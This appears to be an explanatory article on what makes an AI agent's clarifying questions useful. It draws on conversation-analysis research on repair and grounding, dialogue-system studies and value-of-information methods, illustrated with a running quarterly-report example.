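# What makes an AI agent's clarifying question useful: evidence from conversational repair

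## How people repair misunderstanding, and why agents need to ask

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user to settle what a request means or requires before completing it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for instance to search files, run code or send email. People leave things out when they instruct agents, as they do with each other. A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to do the job as the user wants it.

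Suppose a user types, "Send the quarterly report to the Paris team." The report doesn't exist yet, so the agent has to write it first, and "quarterly" could refer to calendar or fiscal quarters. If the company's financial year begins in February, the third calendar quarter runs from July to September, but the third fiscal quarter runs from August to October. The two reports would look similar but have different totals. The user knows which one Paris needs, but may not have noticed that the request was ambiguous.

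The agent can guess that the user means the calendar quarter, for example, then write the report and send it. The user avoids an interruption if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, people in Paris will have the wrong figures, perhaps for weeks, until somebody there compares them with another document.

The agent can also open last quarter's report or check which months earlier reports to Paris covered. This takes computing time but none of the user's time, and it may well settle the matter. If the agent finds reports of both kinds, though, it still has to guess, with a little more evidence.

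The agent can also ask. Asking takes some of the user's attention, may delay the job until the user replies, and works only if the user knows the answer. OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the manual page for one agent's question tool, reserves the tool for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user" and excludes anything the agent can derive from the request, the code or a sensible default. Under that rule, whether the agent should ask about the quarter depends on what is in the files.

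People face much the same choice when they do not quite follow what someone has said, and researchers have spent about fifty years studying how they handle it.

### Repair in conversation

Much of that research comes from conversation analysis, which the sociologist Harvey Sacks developed with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Analysts record naturally occurring talk, such as family dinner conversation, and transcribe it in fine detail, including cut-off words and silences of a few tenths of a second. They then compare many instances of the same kind of event and look for regularities. Trott and Rossano (2017), in *Theoretical Concerns for the Integration of Repair*, describe the method as observational, mostly qualitative and inductive. Analysts judge how a listener understood a remark mainly by what the listener did next. The method is good at showing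 what people regularly do, but it does not by itself measure whether a different question would have worked better.

Later work on repair builds on *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977). Repair refers to the practices people use to deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff and colleagues chose the word over "correction" because many of the cases they recorded involved no mistake. One speaker searches for a forgotten name, and another starts to say that the bell rang and changes it to "the doorbell", although "bell" was not wrong. People also often let plain errors pass without repairing them. Schegloff and colleagues concluded that anything can in principle be repaired, and they called whatever a repair deals with the trouble source. "Quarterly" in the request above is an ordinary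 word, correctly used, but it becomes a trouble source when somebody has to act on it.

One of their shortest examples shows the parts of a repair sequence. A speaker announces that Sibbie's sister has had a baby boy. The listener asks, "Who?" The speaker answers, "Sibbie's sister," and the listener says, "Oh really?"

The first of these turns contains the trouble source, although nothing marks it as trouble at the time. The second turn, "Who?", initiates the repair. It pauses the conversation and locates the problem, since it can only be about the person, not the baby or the event. The third turn supplies the solution by simply repeating the name, so the speaker evidently thinks the listener didn't hear or catch it. The listener then responds to the news with "Oh really?", as they would have done two turns earlier without the problem, and the conversation resumes.

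Here the listener initiated the repair, which makes it an other-initiated repair, and the original speaker carried it out. A clarifying question most resembles this kind of repair. Speakers also initiate repairs on their own talk, and sometimes the listener supplies the solution. Repairs can also fail. In one recording, Roger asks what Ken thinks, Ken says "Hm?" after two seconds of silence, and Roger tells him to forget it. But the vast majority of repairs in the recordings succeed, and quickly.

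Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues attribute this to speakers having the first opportunities to do so, during the turn that contains the problem and in the brief space after it. Listeners nearly always wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer. In a game of water tag, a boy counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and a playmate waits until he reaches ten to ask, "Eleven?" When listeners step in, they mostly point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they clearly know the correction. For example, when a man says he likes the waiter over there, his friend asks, "Wait-er?" He answers, "Waitress, sorry", and the friend tells him that is better.

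This is the preference for self-correction. "Preference" here is a technical term for a pattern in how talk is organised, not for what the participants would like. The original recordings were in English, but Moerman (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, found the same organisation of repair in conversations in three Tai dialects.

Schegloff and colleagues also give a reason why listeners so seldom supply the correction themselves. A repair takes the place of whatever the listener would otherwise have said next, and someone who understands a remark well enough to correct it can usually respond to it, and does so instead. By the same reasoning, an agent that can tell from the files which quarter the user means should write the report without asking.

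### How much understanding is enough

The 1977 account describes how people deal with trouble once somebody has raised it, but explains less about how sure a listener needs to be before carrying on. Clark and Brennan took up that question in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), using a model that Clark and Schaefer had published in 1989. Clark and Brennan use "grounding" to mean the process by which people establish that one has understood what the other meant.

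Clark and Brennan open with a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". In Clark and Brennan's account, a contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. When Alan finished his sentence, he had presented his question but not yet succeeded in asking it. Barbara apparently understood the first part and heard the last phrase, but wasn't sure what he meant by it, so she asked about that phrase alone. Her "no" then completed the acceptance, because an answer shows how the listener understood the question.

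People seek evidence of understanding only until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and that criterion varies with the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back word for word more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit makes a number useless. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man arranging to meet a friend: if he hates being stood up in public, he will want stronger evidence that the friend has understood him. An agent preparing a rough draft that only the user will read could reasonably accept less certainty about what "quarterly" means than one sending figures that the Paris office will use to set a budget.

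Grounding also takes effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how two people settle what a phrase refers to. The partners repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it, and they try to minimise their joint effort. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort and contrast it with an older idea that speakers should produce sentences their listeners will understand at once. Real speakers are short of time, make slips and often do not know what the listener knows, so it can take less joint effort for the speaker to say something rough and the listener to help finish it.

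On this view, an eight-word request to an agent is a sensible way to save effort. The user leaves out many details, most of which the agent would have got right anyway, and relies on it to raise any that matter. The user loses that saving if they have to answer questions the agent could have looked up, and loses more if the agent sends the wrong report.

Least collaborative effort also helps explain the preference for self-correction. A speaker can usually fix a phrase within the same turn, while a listener who wants it fixed has to add turns to the conversation. How much effort those extra turns take depends on the medium. People talking face to face share a place, see and hear each other, receive words as they are spoken, can react while the other is still speaking, and take turns in order. Email has none of these features, though it lets people revise a message before sending it and reread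 it afterwards. Clark and Brennan expect people to do more within each turn when changing speakers takes more effort, and to avoid relying on others to start repairs when messages arrive with a delay. Exchanges with agents are much like email in this respect.

### How an agent asks

An agent can ask a question by stopping and writing to the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model calls tools until it produces a message for the user, which may be a follow-up question instead of a result. Several agents now also have a tool for asking questions in the middle of a task.

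Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes how this works for its Claude models. The model calls a tool named AskUserQuestion with the text of the question, a set of options with a short description of each, and a setting for whether the user may choose more than one. The application running the model displays the question and pauses execution, indefinitely if necessary, until the user picks an option or types their own answer. It then returns a record pairing each question with its answer, which the model uses to continue the task. For the quarterly report, the question might be "Which quarter should the report cover?", with July to September and August to October as the options.

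Anthropic allows one to four questions in a call, with two to four options each. The *Ask User Tool* in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has the same four-question limit and adds free-text and yes/no types. Putting several questions into one call fits Clark and Brennan's argument that each change of speaker takes considerable effort. Neither Anthropic nor OpenClaw makes its question tool available to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a job. A subagent that discovers the company's two calendars while collecting figures therefore has to report the problem to the main agent or guess.

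An agent can ask a question and keep working. A normal tool call pauses the model's turn until the result arrives, but OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes calls that let the model continue without waiting. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI applied this idea to questions in test versions of Codex at the start of September 2026. The model sends its questions, gets an immediate acknowledgement and continues working, then receives the answers in a later turn. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the user sees a count of pending questions and can answer them, leave them for later or skip them, in which case the agent gets no reply. An agent waiting to hear about the quarter could meanwhile compile August and September, which belong in both versions, but it could not sensibly finish the report. Vaughan advises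 using the blocking tool when the whole next step depends on the user's decision.

Exchanges with either kind of tool differ from conversation in their timing. Trott and Rossano note that the gap between turns in conversation averages about 0.2 seconds, while a user may not get to an agent's question until hours later. In conversation, a listener's slight delay gives the speaker a chance to notice a problem and fix it unprompted, but a delay from an agent usually means that it is still working.

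A listener's "Who?" also needs no explanation, because it nearly always comes in the turn right after the words that caused the trouble. An agent may read forty files before it finds that "quarterly" is ambiguous. By then, the user may be thinking about something else and some of the finished work may rest on the wrong interpretation, so the agent has to include the context in its question.

The user also has no face to watch. Clark and Brennan regard continued attention as the most basic evidence that a listener is following, and a puzzled look is often enough to make a speaker back up and rephrase. An agent gives the user very little evidence of this kind while it works. If it never asks, the first real evidence of how it understood the request may be the finished report, after it has reached Paris. Written questions do have advantages, since they stay on the screen and the user can check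 with the finance department before answering.

Agents have reason to ask, but they still have to work out what to ask about. Most requests have many gaps, and few of them affect the result. Agents also have to work out how to word a question for someone who has not seen what they have seen, and when to interrupt. It is also hard to tell whether an agent does any of this well. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and some of these give the agent nobody to ask. OpenAI's prompting guide for its GPT-5.3 Codex model recommended a "non-interactive" mode for evaluations and added that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. Other benchmarks supply a user, often played by a second language model, and their designers have to find a way to tell useful questions from useless ones.

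## What kind of problem the question addresses

An agent preparing a report might ask which quarter the user means, to clarify a word in the request. It might also ask which currency to use, which the user never mentioned, or whether the user really wants to send unaudited figures to Paris. Dialogue researchers have mostly classified such questions by the stage at which understanding failed.

### Levels of understanding

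In the mid-1990s the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Jens Allwood independently divided communication into four levels. A listener has to attend to the speaker, hear the words, understand what the speaker means by them, and take up the action the speaker proposes. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, explain Clark's version with an example in which Anna tells Barny to sit down. Barny cannot do as she asks unless he understands her, and he cannot understand her unless he hears her. Success at one level is therefore evidence of success at the levels below it. If Barny sits down, Anna can conclude that he was paying attention, heard her and understood. If he only repeats her words, she can conclude that he heard them but not that he understood them, because he may not know the language.

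| Level | A question in conversation | A similar question from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | "Are you talking to me?" | "Did you mean this message for me or for Dana?" |
| Hearing | "What did you say?" | "Your message stops after 'send the'. What comes next?" |
| Meaning | "Which Peter?" | "Which quarter do you mean?" |
| Intended action | "Do I take the stairs up or down?" | "Should I send the report now or after the audit?" |

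An agent that reads typed messages seldom has trouble with the lowest two levels, though an agent that takes spoken instructions still can.

Around 2000, spoken dialogue systems decided whether to check something with the user based only on the speech recogniser's confidence. A system might check that it had heard "Peter" correctly but never ask which Peter the user meant. In *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue* (2004), Schlangen proposed that a system should keep a confidence score for every stage of interpretation and combine the scores before deciding whether to ask. Suppose a user wants to send someone a file, and the recogniser can't tell whether they said "Sandy" or "Andy". If Sandy has been more prominent in the conversation, the system should choose Sandy and mention the name in its reply, without asking.

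Schlangen found the level of meaning too coarse for classifying these problems, so he divided it further. A listener may not know a word, may be unable to tell who had the telescope in "I saw a man with a telescope", or may not know which object a phrase refers to. A listener can also understand two sentences separately but miss the connection between them. If a witness says that Max fell and that John pushed him, a judge may want to check that the push caused the fall. Schlangen tested the idea in a small program that followed conversations about appointments. When somebody says "How about Saturday?" on a Friday, the program marks the day for checking, because people usually call the next day "tomorrow". The program was a proof of concept with simulated speech recognition, and Schlangen found it hard to set the weights and thresholds by hand.

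In 2003, Malte Gabsdil, who worked on dialogue systems, suggested a test for telling clarification requests from other questions. A question counts as a clarification request if the person asking it could not sensibly have said "OK" first. When Lara says there are only two people in the class, Matthew can reply "Two people?", but "OK. Two people?" sounds odd. But when a sergeant reports an accident, a lieutenant can reply "OK. Who is hurt?", so by this test the lieutenant is asking an ordinary question.

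Benotti and Blackburn argue that the test excludes too much, because "OK" may mean only "I heard you". Somebody following directions on a map can say "OK. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" and still be checking the directions. They therefore replace "OK" with a claim to have succeeded at a particular level. "OK, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" no longer works as a check on the instruction. The same test works on an agent's questions. An agent could naturally write "I know which quarter you mean. Should the figures be in euros?", so the question isn't about the meaning of the request. But "I have finished the report. Should the figures be in euros?" would be strange unless the agent was offering to redo the work, so the question must concern the action.

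How often people ask about each level depends on what they are doing. Benotti and Blackburn compared four collections of recorded dialogue. Questions about the intended action made up 2% of clarification requests in general conversation and meetings, 12% in telephone calls to a travel agent and 22% when one person told another how to build a model plane. In the fourth collection, where one player directed another through a three-dimensional game, they made up more than half (the paper's text gives 65% and its table 53%). Some of that increase may come from the definition, since Benotti and Blackburn annotated the game themselves and counted questions such as "and around the corner?", which other researchers treat as ordinary questions. They also suggest that such tasks produce more questions about the intended action because only one of the players knew the task, the other found out at once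 if an instruction failed, and both expected to lose money for pressing a wrong button. Agents often work under similar conditions, so their questions should also be mostly about the intended action.

### One word, several problems

A question's wording doesn't always show which level of problem it addresses. *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* (Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, 2001) describes an imagined travel system that asks a caller whether to go via Paris or Amsterdam. The caller says, "Paris?" The system could answer "Yes, Paris", which would help a caller who wasn't sure they had heard the name correctly. "Paris, France" would help one who wasn't sure which Paris the system meant. The system could also explain that Paris is the quickest route although Amsterdam is the cheapest, which would help a caller who wondered why anyone would go via Paris. Taking "Paris?" as the caller's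 choice and posting the ticket would help none of them.

Purver and colleagues distinguish four readings of such a question:

- The clausal reading is about what the speaker was asking or asserting: "Are you asking whether I want to go via Paris?"
- The constituent reading is about what a part of the utterance refers to: "Which Paris?"
- The lexical reading is about the words themselves: "Did you say 'Paris'?"
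- The correction reading suggests a slip: "Did you mean to say 'Paris'?"

None of these labels quite covers a caller's question about why the system suggested Paris, which belongs at Clark's level of intended action. Schlangen also objects that a caller could ask the clausal question either because they missed the name or because they can't tell which city it refers to, and the label does not record which.

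Purver and colleagues marked every clarification request in about 150,000 words of British conversation to see how common each reading was. The clausal reading accounted for 46.5% of the requests, the lexical for 35%, the constituent for 14.5% and the correction for 2.4%. A bare repeated phrase, such as "Paris?", occurred with all four readings, but it was clausal in nearly nine cases out of ten. A single annotator marked the requests and, where the question alone was unclear, looked at the reply and at whether the asker seemed satisfied with it. In one recording, George mentions a piece of spunyarn, which is tarred rope. The listener says "Spunyarn?", George says "Spunyarn, yes", and the listener has to ask again, "What's spunyarn?"

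George and his listener lost a few seconds, but an agent's ambiguous question can cause a much longer delay. An agent that replies "Paris?" when asked to send the quarterly report to the Paris team might be checking for a typo, because the company also has a Parts team. It might know of two teams in Paris, or it might have noticed that these reports normally go to Lyon. If the user types "yes" and goes into a meeting, that settles the first possibility and perhaps the third, but the agent may have to wait all afternoon to ask which Paris team the user meant.

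### Questions about things nobody said

All four readings concern an earlier remark. Schlangen includes this in the definition of a clarification request, which is about an utterance, whereas a normal question is about the world. In the British conversations, more than 96% of the requests concerned something at most four sentences back. Many of the questions agents need to ask don't fit this description. For example, if the user forgot to mention that the Paris team needs the report in French, the agent hasn't misread the request.

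Conversation analysis describes such questions, but does not class them as repair. Analysts call a question and its answer, or a request and its response, an adjacency pair, because the first turn creates an expectation of the second. Schegloff (2007), in *Insert expansion*, describes how the person due to respond can put another short exchange between the two turns. He divides these insertions into two kinds, one of which repairs the first turn. Marrese (2023), in *Post-first insert expansion (sequence)*, gives the example of someone who hears "Have you ever tried a clinic?", says "What?", hears the question again and then answers it.

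The other kind of question gets information the asker needs in order to respond. In an example from *Pre-second insert expansion (sequence)* (Marrese, 2023), a customer asks for a bottle of Mich, a beer. The seller understands the request but asks, "Are you twenty one?" The customer says no, and the seller refuses the sale. In another example, a woman who has invited a friend to visit asks which part of town the friend lives in, because she needs to know the starting point to give directions.

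"What?" can follow almost any remark, but questions of the second kind, as Marrese explains, vary with the type of request and the type of response due. An agent with a good command of language can notice that "quarterly" has two meanings. To notice that nobody has said which exchange rate to use, it also needs some knowledge of financial reporting, just as the seller has to know the drinking age.

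The questions from the previous section fall on both sides. "Which quarter do you mean?" repairs the request, as does "By the Paris team, do you mean sales or finance?" The following establish what the agent needs for the job:

- "Should the figures be in euros or dollars?"
- "May I email people outside the company?"
- "Should I replace last quarter's file or keep both?"

Research on everyday talk offers less guidance about questions like these three. Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence organization*, looked for both kinds of insertion in recordings of informal talk among family and friends in 12 languages. They found repair in all 12 but the other kind in only nine, even though they required three examples of repair per language and accepted a single clear example of the other kind. They do not suggest that the other kind is impossible in the remaining three languages. In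 shops and emergency calls, by contrast, Marrese notes that such questions often come several in a row. A dispatcher has to find out where the caller is and how serious the situation is before sending anyone. Much of an agent's work is more like the dispatcher's than like informal talk.

A question can also raise both kinds of problem. Schegloff, in *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction*, analyses a telephone call in which Bonnie, a teenager, asks Jim to lend her his gun. "What gun?" he asks. He has a lot of them, and explains that he meant to ask which one. At first this looks like repair, as if Bonnie had a particular gun in mind, but she asks whether he has a really long one, then says that the kind doesn't matter, and they begin discussing what would suit her purpose. Jim also wants to know what that purpose is. She is performing a pantomime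 in her drama class to a record of "Annie Get Your Gun". He agrees to the request about 80 lines of transcript after she makes it. "Which quarter?" could lead to a similar discussion if the user has never thought about the difference and first has to work out what Paris will do with the figures.

Another difficulty with Jim's "why" is that a question about an intended action can also be a mild objection to it. *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake* contrasts two questions from the model plane recordings. The builder who asks "in between how?" seems willing to follow the instruction but needs a detail, while the question "why below?" casts doubt on the instruction itself. An agent that asks why the report is going to Paris may only want to know how much to explain in it, but the user could reasonably take the question as a challenge.

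### People and models building in Minecraft

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) compared what people and language models ask about when they follow instructions. They used existing conversations from a Minecraft-like building game. The architect can see the target structure but can't place blocks, so they have to tell the builder, who can't see it, where the blocks go. For 100 of these conversations, the researchers combined expert annotations of phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" when it could mean either end, with expert annotations of where players asked for clarification or confirmation.

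There were 40 ambiguous phrases, 24 referring to parts of the conversation and 16 to objects in the game, and there were 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. Madge and colleagues found only one ambiguous phrase that was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. Builders asked about what the architect had left out. One builder, told to add two blocks on either side of a yellow one to make a T, asked, "what color blocks?" Another, told to place two orange blocks to the right of the last one, asked how to orient them. In Schegloff's terms, most of these questions establish what the builder needs for the job.

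The researchers then gave several language models the conversation up to each of these points, along with the block positions as text, and recorded their replies. In 16 phrases, it was ambiguous which object the architect meant, and the human builders had never asked. Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, asked a relevant question five times. The other models did so between zero and three times, and Llama 2 only when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step. When a colour or orientation was missing, the models sometimes asked much the same questions as the people had, but at greater length.

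These numbers are small, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are much weaker than those that run agents now. They also had less information than the players, because Madge and colleagues found it hard to give them a sense of perspective, without which an instruction about "left" or "right" may make no sense. Some of the models' extra questions may be due to this. The result for people is more certain, at least for this game.

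Many of the ambiguous phrases needed no clarification, so the models were not necessarily more careful. When an architect says "that's perfect", it makes no difference whether "that" is the last block or the whole tower. A builder's "like this?" is just as vague, but the architect can correct whatever looks wrong. Questions about these phrases would only have slowed the game down.

Other ambiguities did cause trouble. One architect asked for a block "on each side of the previous one". The builder guessed the wrong block and had to redo the work after the architect wrote "not the one you just placed". Given the same instruction, a model asked whether it referred to a particular green block or to blocks near the centre. In another conversation, the architect wanted "the same thing on the other side", and the builder ended up making extensive changes. At the same point, a model asked whether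 to mirror the blocks. An early question might have saved work in both games, but nobody answered the models' questions, and Madge and colleagues say they did not examine how useful asking would have been.

The builders also often placed the blocks and then wrote "like that?", which the models never did. This was a good substitute for asking because the architect was watching and a misplaced block is easy to remove. By Clark's reasoning, the architect also learns more from the block than from a question, since it shows at once what the builder heard, understood and took the task to be. Acting first makes less sense when mistakes are permanent, and Benotti and Blackburn suggest that people ask more when they can't reverse an action. An agent can show the user a draft with July to September in the heading and let them object, but an objection comes too late once the email has reached Paris.

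### Gaps in agent tasks

People who design agent tests have borrowed little of this vocabulary. They usually classify gaps in a task by what is wrong with the information or by which part of the task it concerns. HiL-Bench, a benchmark that deliberately plants such gaps, classifies them the first way.

Information can be missing, ambiguous or contradictory. It is missing if neither the request nor the files specify the currency. It is ambiguous if "quarterly" fits two sets of months. It is contradictory if the user wants customers' names in the report and a note in the reports folder forbids sending names abroad. Ambiguity calls for repair, while missing information usually calls for the seller's kind of question. A contradiction most resembles the rare correction reading, since somebody seems to have made a mistake. Schlangen gives the example of a teacher who repeats a pupil's sum, "3 +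 4 = 8?" The teacher knows the right answer, but the agent may not know whether the user or the note is out of date.

Agents also discover these problems at different points. A careful reader may spot an ambiguous word in the request, but only someone who has read both documents can notice a contradiction between them. Missing information may stay hidden until the agent tries to act. In the three-dimensional game that Benotti and Blackburn studied, one player tells the other to put an object in cabinet nine. The instruction is clear until the second player sees that the cabinets have no numbers.

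The other classification divides what an agent needs to know into goal, input, constraint and context. For the quarterly report, these might be:

- **Goal:** whether Paris wants a record of past sales or a basis for next year's budget.
- **Input:** which of two versions of the September sales file is the final one.
- **Constraint:** whether the report has to fit on two pages.
- **Context:** whether the people in Paris already know that a large customer has left.

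The two classifications are independent, so a page limit can be missing, ambiguous ("keep it short") or in conflict with a list of required tables. The second classification helps an agent decide where to look before asking. The September files may carry dates or a note from whoever approved them, and a style guide may give the page limit, but often only the user can say what the report is for. It also helps the agent estimate how much work a late correction would take, since a mistaken goal can mean rewriting the whole report, while a missed page limit may only mean cutting it.

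An agent can't use either classification to decide whether a particular gap deserves a question. The currency and the paper size are both missing constraints, but the wrong paper size will only make the margins slightly odd for a reader in Paris, while the wrong currency will make every figure in the report misleading.

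## Whether a question is worth its cost

The currency is worth asking about, but the paper size probably isn't. In the 1960s, decision theorists including Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard worked out how to quantify such judgements using the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding.

An agent that gets its information from a person also has to subtract what asking costs. The net value of a question is the expected outcome of deciding after the answer, minus the expected outcome of the best decision now, minus the cost of asking:

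V(q) = Σ P(y) · max E[U(a) | y] − max E[U(a)] − c(q)

Here q is the question, y is a possible reply, a is an action, U(a) is how good the action's result would be, and c(q) is the cost of asking. The sum covers all possible replies because the agent doesn't know which one it will get. For each reply, the agent takes the best action given that reply. If the same action is best whatever the user says, the first two terms are equal, so asking only loses c(q).

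*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this formula into a procedure. The agent drafts a few questions, generates plausible replies to each and calculates each question's net value. It asks the one with the highest value, takes the reply into account and repeats the process. It acts when no question has a positive net value or when it reaches its question limit.

### The quarterly report in minutes

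Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user means the calendar quarter and a 0.3 probability that they mean the fiscal quarter. A wrong guess takes 40 minutes to fix, because somebody has to redo the report and explain the mistake to Paris. Asking takes 2 minutes. If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the calendar quarter, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes. If the user is certain to know the answer, asking removes that loss, so the answer is worth 12 minutes and the question is worth 10 after subtracting the time it takes to ask.

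Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

| Situation | Value of the answer (minutes) | After subtracting 2 minutes for asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user certainly knows | 12 | 10 |
| The user can answer only 80% of the time | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| The user always answers, but is wrong 10% of the time | 8 | 6 |
| The files have already made the calendar quarter 96% likely | 1.6 | −0.4 |
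| The user will check a draft anyway, and a correction takes 5 minutes | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If the user can't answer, the agent goes back to its original guess, which is still right 70% of the time. Wrong answers do more damage because the agent acts on them. A user who is wrong one time in ten therefore reduces the question's value more than one who says "I don't know" one time in five.

The last two rows show when an agent can reasonably proceed without asking first. Looking through the files may leave too little doubt to justify a question. A draft makes mistakes easy to correct, as it did for the Minecraft builders who placed a block and wrote "like that?"

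The time a mistake would waste matters as much as its probability. If asking takes 2 minutes and a mistake would waste 40, the agent should ask a user who certainly knows the answer whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If Paris will use the figures to set a budget and a mistake would waste 400 minutes, the agent should ask at anything above 0.5%. An answer can also become less useful while the agent works, because some answers arrive too late to use.

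### Information that changes nothing

Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the Paris team will discuss the report on Monday or Tuesday, and considers the two equally likely. The report will go out today in either case. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about the meeting day is therefore one bit, while the uncertainty about the quarter, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, is only 0.88 bits. An agent that picked the question with the most informative answer would ask about the meeting day. This would take 2 minutes of the user's time and wouldn't change the report.

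*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. An agent has to predict a coin toss, and there is also a hidden number unrelated to the coin. If the number can be anything from 1 to 1,024, learning it provides ten bits of information but still leaves the agent with an even chance of predicting the coin. Learning how the coin fell provides only one bit but makes the agent certain to succeed. The paper also describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking when the user needs to arrive would tell the agent which flight to book, while asking which airline they prefer would only tell it something about the user.

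Linguists came to similar conclusions about questions between people. Jonathan Ginzburg, who helped classify the readings of "Paris?", argued in *Resolving Questions* (1995) that whether an answer resolves a question depends on the asker's goal and what they already know. A passenger about to leave a plane in Helsinki knows where she is if she can say "Helsinki". If she is getting out of a taxi there, the same answer suggests she is lost. Similarly, an agent might ask which quarter a user means, and the user might reply "the third". The reply is true, but the agent still can't tell which one the user means, because both candidates are third quarters.

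Robert van Rooij made the link with decision theory explicit in *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems* (2003). In this account, people ask questions because they have to choose between actions, and a question is useful to the extent that its answers can be expected to improve that choice. This helps explain why someone who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper is usually satisfied with the name of one shop, since that is enough to decide where to go and a complete list would not improve the decision.

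### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic is simple given the probabilities and costs, but an agent has to estimate them, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so.

Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, used value of information to choose questions for an automated receptionist. They noted that an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations, since one answer may be useful only because of the question it allows next. Later systems mostly avoid this by considering only the next question.

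In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) learned their estimates from StackExchange, a group of websites where people post technical problems and others help. In their example, someone needs help setting environment variables in the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is more likely to help than asking who made their wifi card, which is unlikely to help at all. Asking whether they run a specific version on a specific type of processor will probably just get a "no".

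For a new post, Rao and Daumé's program finds the ten most similar posts in its collection and uses the questions people asked about them as candidates. One neural network estimates how likely each possible answer is, and another estimates how much more complete that answer would make the post. For each question, the program multiplies the two estimates for every answer and adds up the results. Rao and Daumé call this total the expected value of perfect information. The total leaves out the value of acting now, which is the same for every question, and the cost of asking. The program can therefore rank questions but can't determine whether any of them is worth asking.

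The researchers collected about 77,000 posts from three sites and trained the program on about 62,000 of them. Ten experts then judged the candidate questions for 500 of the remaining posts, with two experts per post. In 27.7% of cases, the program's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a network with the same information but without the separate estimates, and 17.5% for random choice. The program's advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the question somebody had really asked about the post and ranked the other nine. The experts also seldom agreed on the best question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.15 on the best question and 0.58 on which questions were acceptable.

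The estimate of usefulness is the weakest part of this method. The network learned to distinguish the answer a post had received from answers to similar posts. The data did not record whether anybody solved the problem, so a question that helpers ask out of habit could score well even if it didn't help.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most informative experiment. A language model writes a sample of possible solutions and several candidate questions, then works out what answer each solution implies for each question. The agent asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly, which for a yes/no question ideally means in half.

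This approach was tested on an animal-guessing game and on programming tasks, where each question asked what the program should do with a particular input. It led to better guesses and more accurate programs than asking the model directly for a good question. The advantage was smaller with more capable models, and all the models tested are now old.

Kobalczyk and colleagues treat every sampled solution as equally likely because a model's own probabilities may reflect what most people want instead of what this user wants, and using those probabilities in the guessing game gave much worse results. In their experiments, they also assume that every question has the same cost and that the user always answers correctly. They leave open how an agent should decide when to stop asking questions.

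With this method, the agent ignores facts that leave the result unchanged, but treats all differences between results as equally serious. Suppose the model writes 20 possible versions of the quarterly report, of which 14 cover the calendar quarter and six the fiscal quarter, while ten are on A4 paper and ten on US Letter. The day of the Paris meeting no longer affects which question the agent asks, because it makes no difference to any of the reports. But the agent would ask about paper size first, because that question splits the reports evenly. Treating all differences as equally serious hardly matters in the guessing game, where one wrong animal is as bad as another.

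In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) focus on tool calls, which are like forms with fields such as a file name, a date or a currency. Their agent, SAGE-Agent, gets its probabilities from the form itself. A field the user has specified counts as certain. If a field has a fixed list of possible values, each value gets an equal share of the probability, and a field with unlimited values gets a very small probability. The agent multiplies these probabilities together, treating the fields as independent, and prefers the question that most increases its chance of filling in the whole form correctly.

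Treating all combinations of options as equally likely makes the calculation easy, but the number of options for a setting is a poor guide to how much that setting matters. If a report tool offers five paper sizes and two currencies, an agent that guesses has a 1 in 10 chance of getting both right. Learning the paper size raises that to 1 in 2, while learning the currency raises it only to 1 in 5, so the agent would ask about paper size first, even if the currency matters more. The calculation also doesn't account for related choices, such as a report for Paris being more likely to need both euros and A4. In practice, a language model proposes the possible tool calls, which may remove some of the implausible options.

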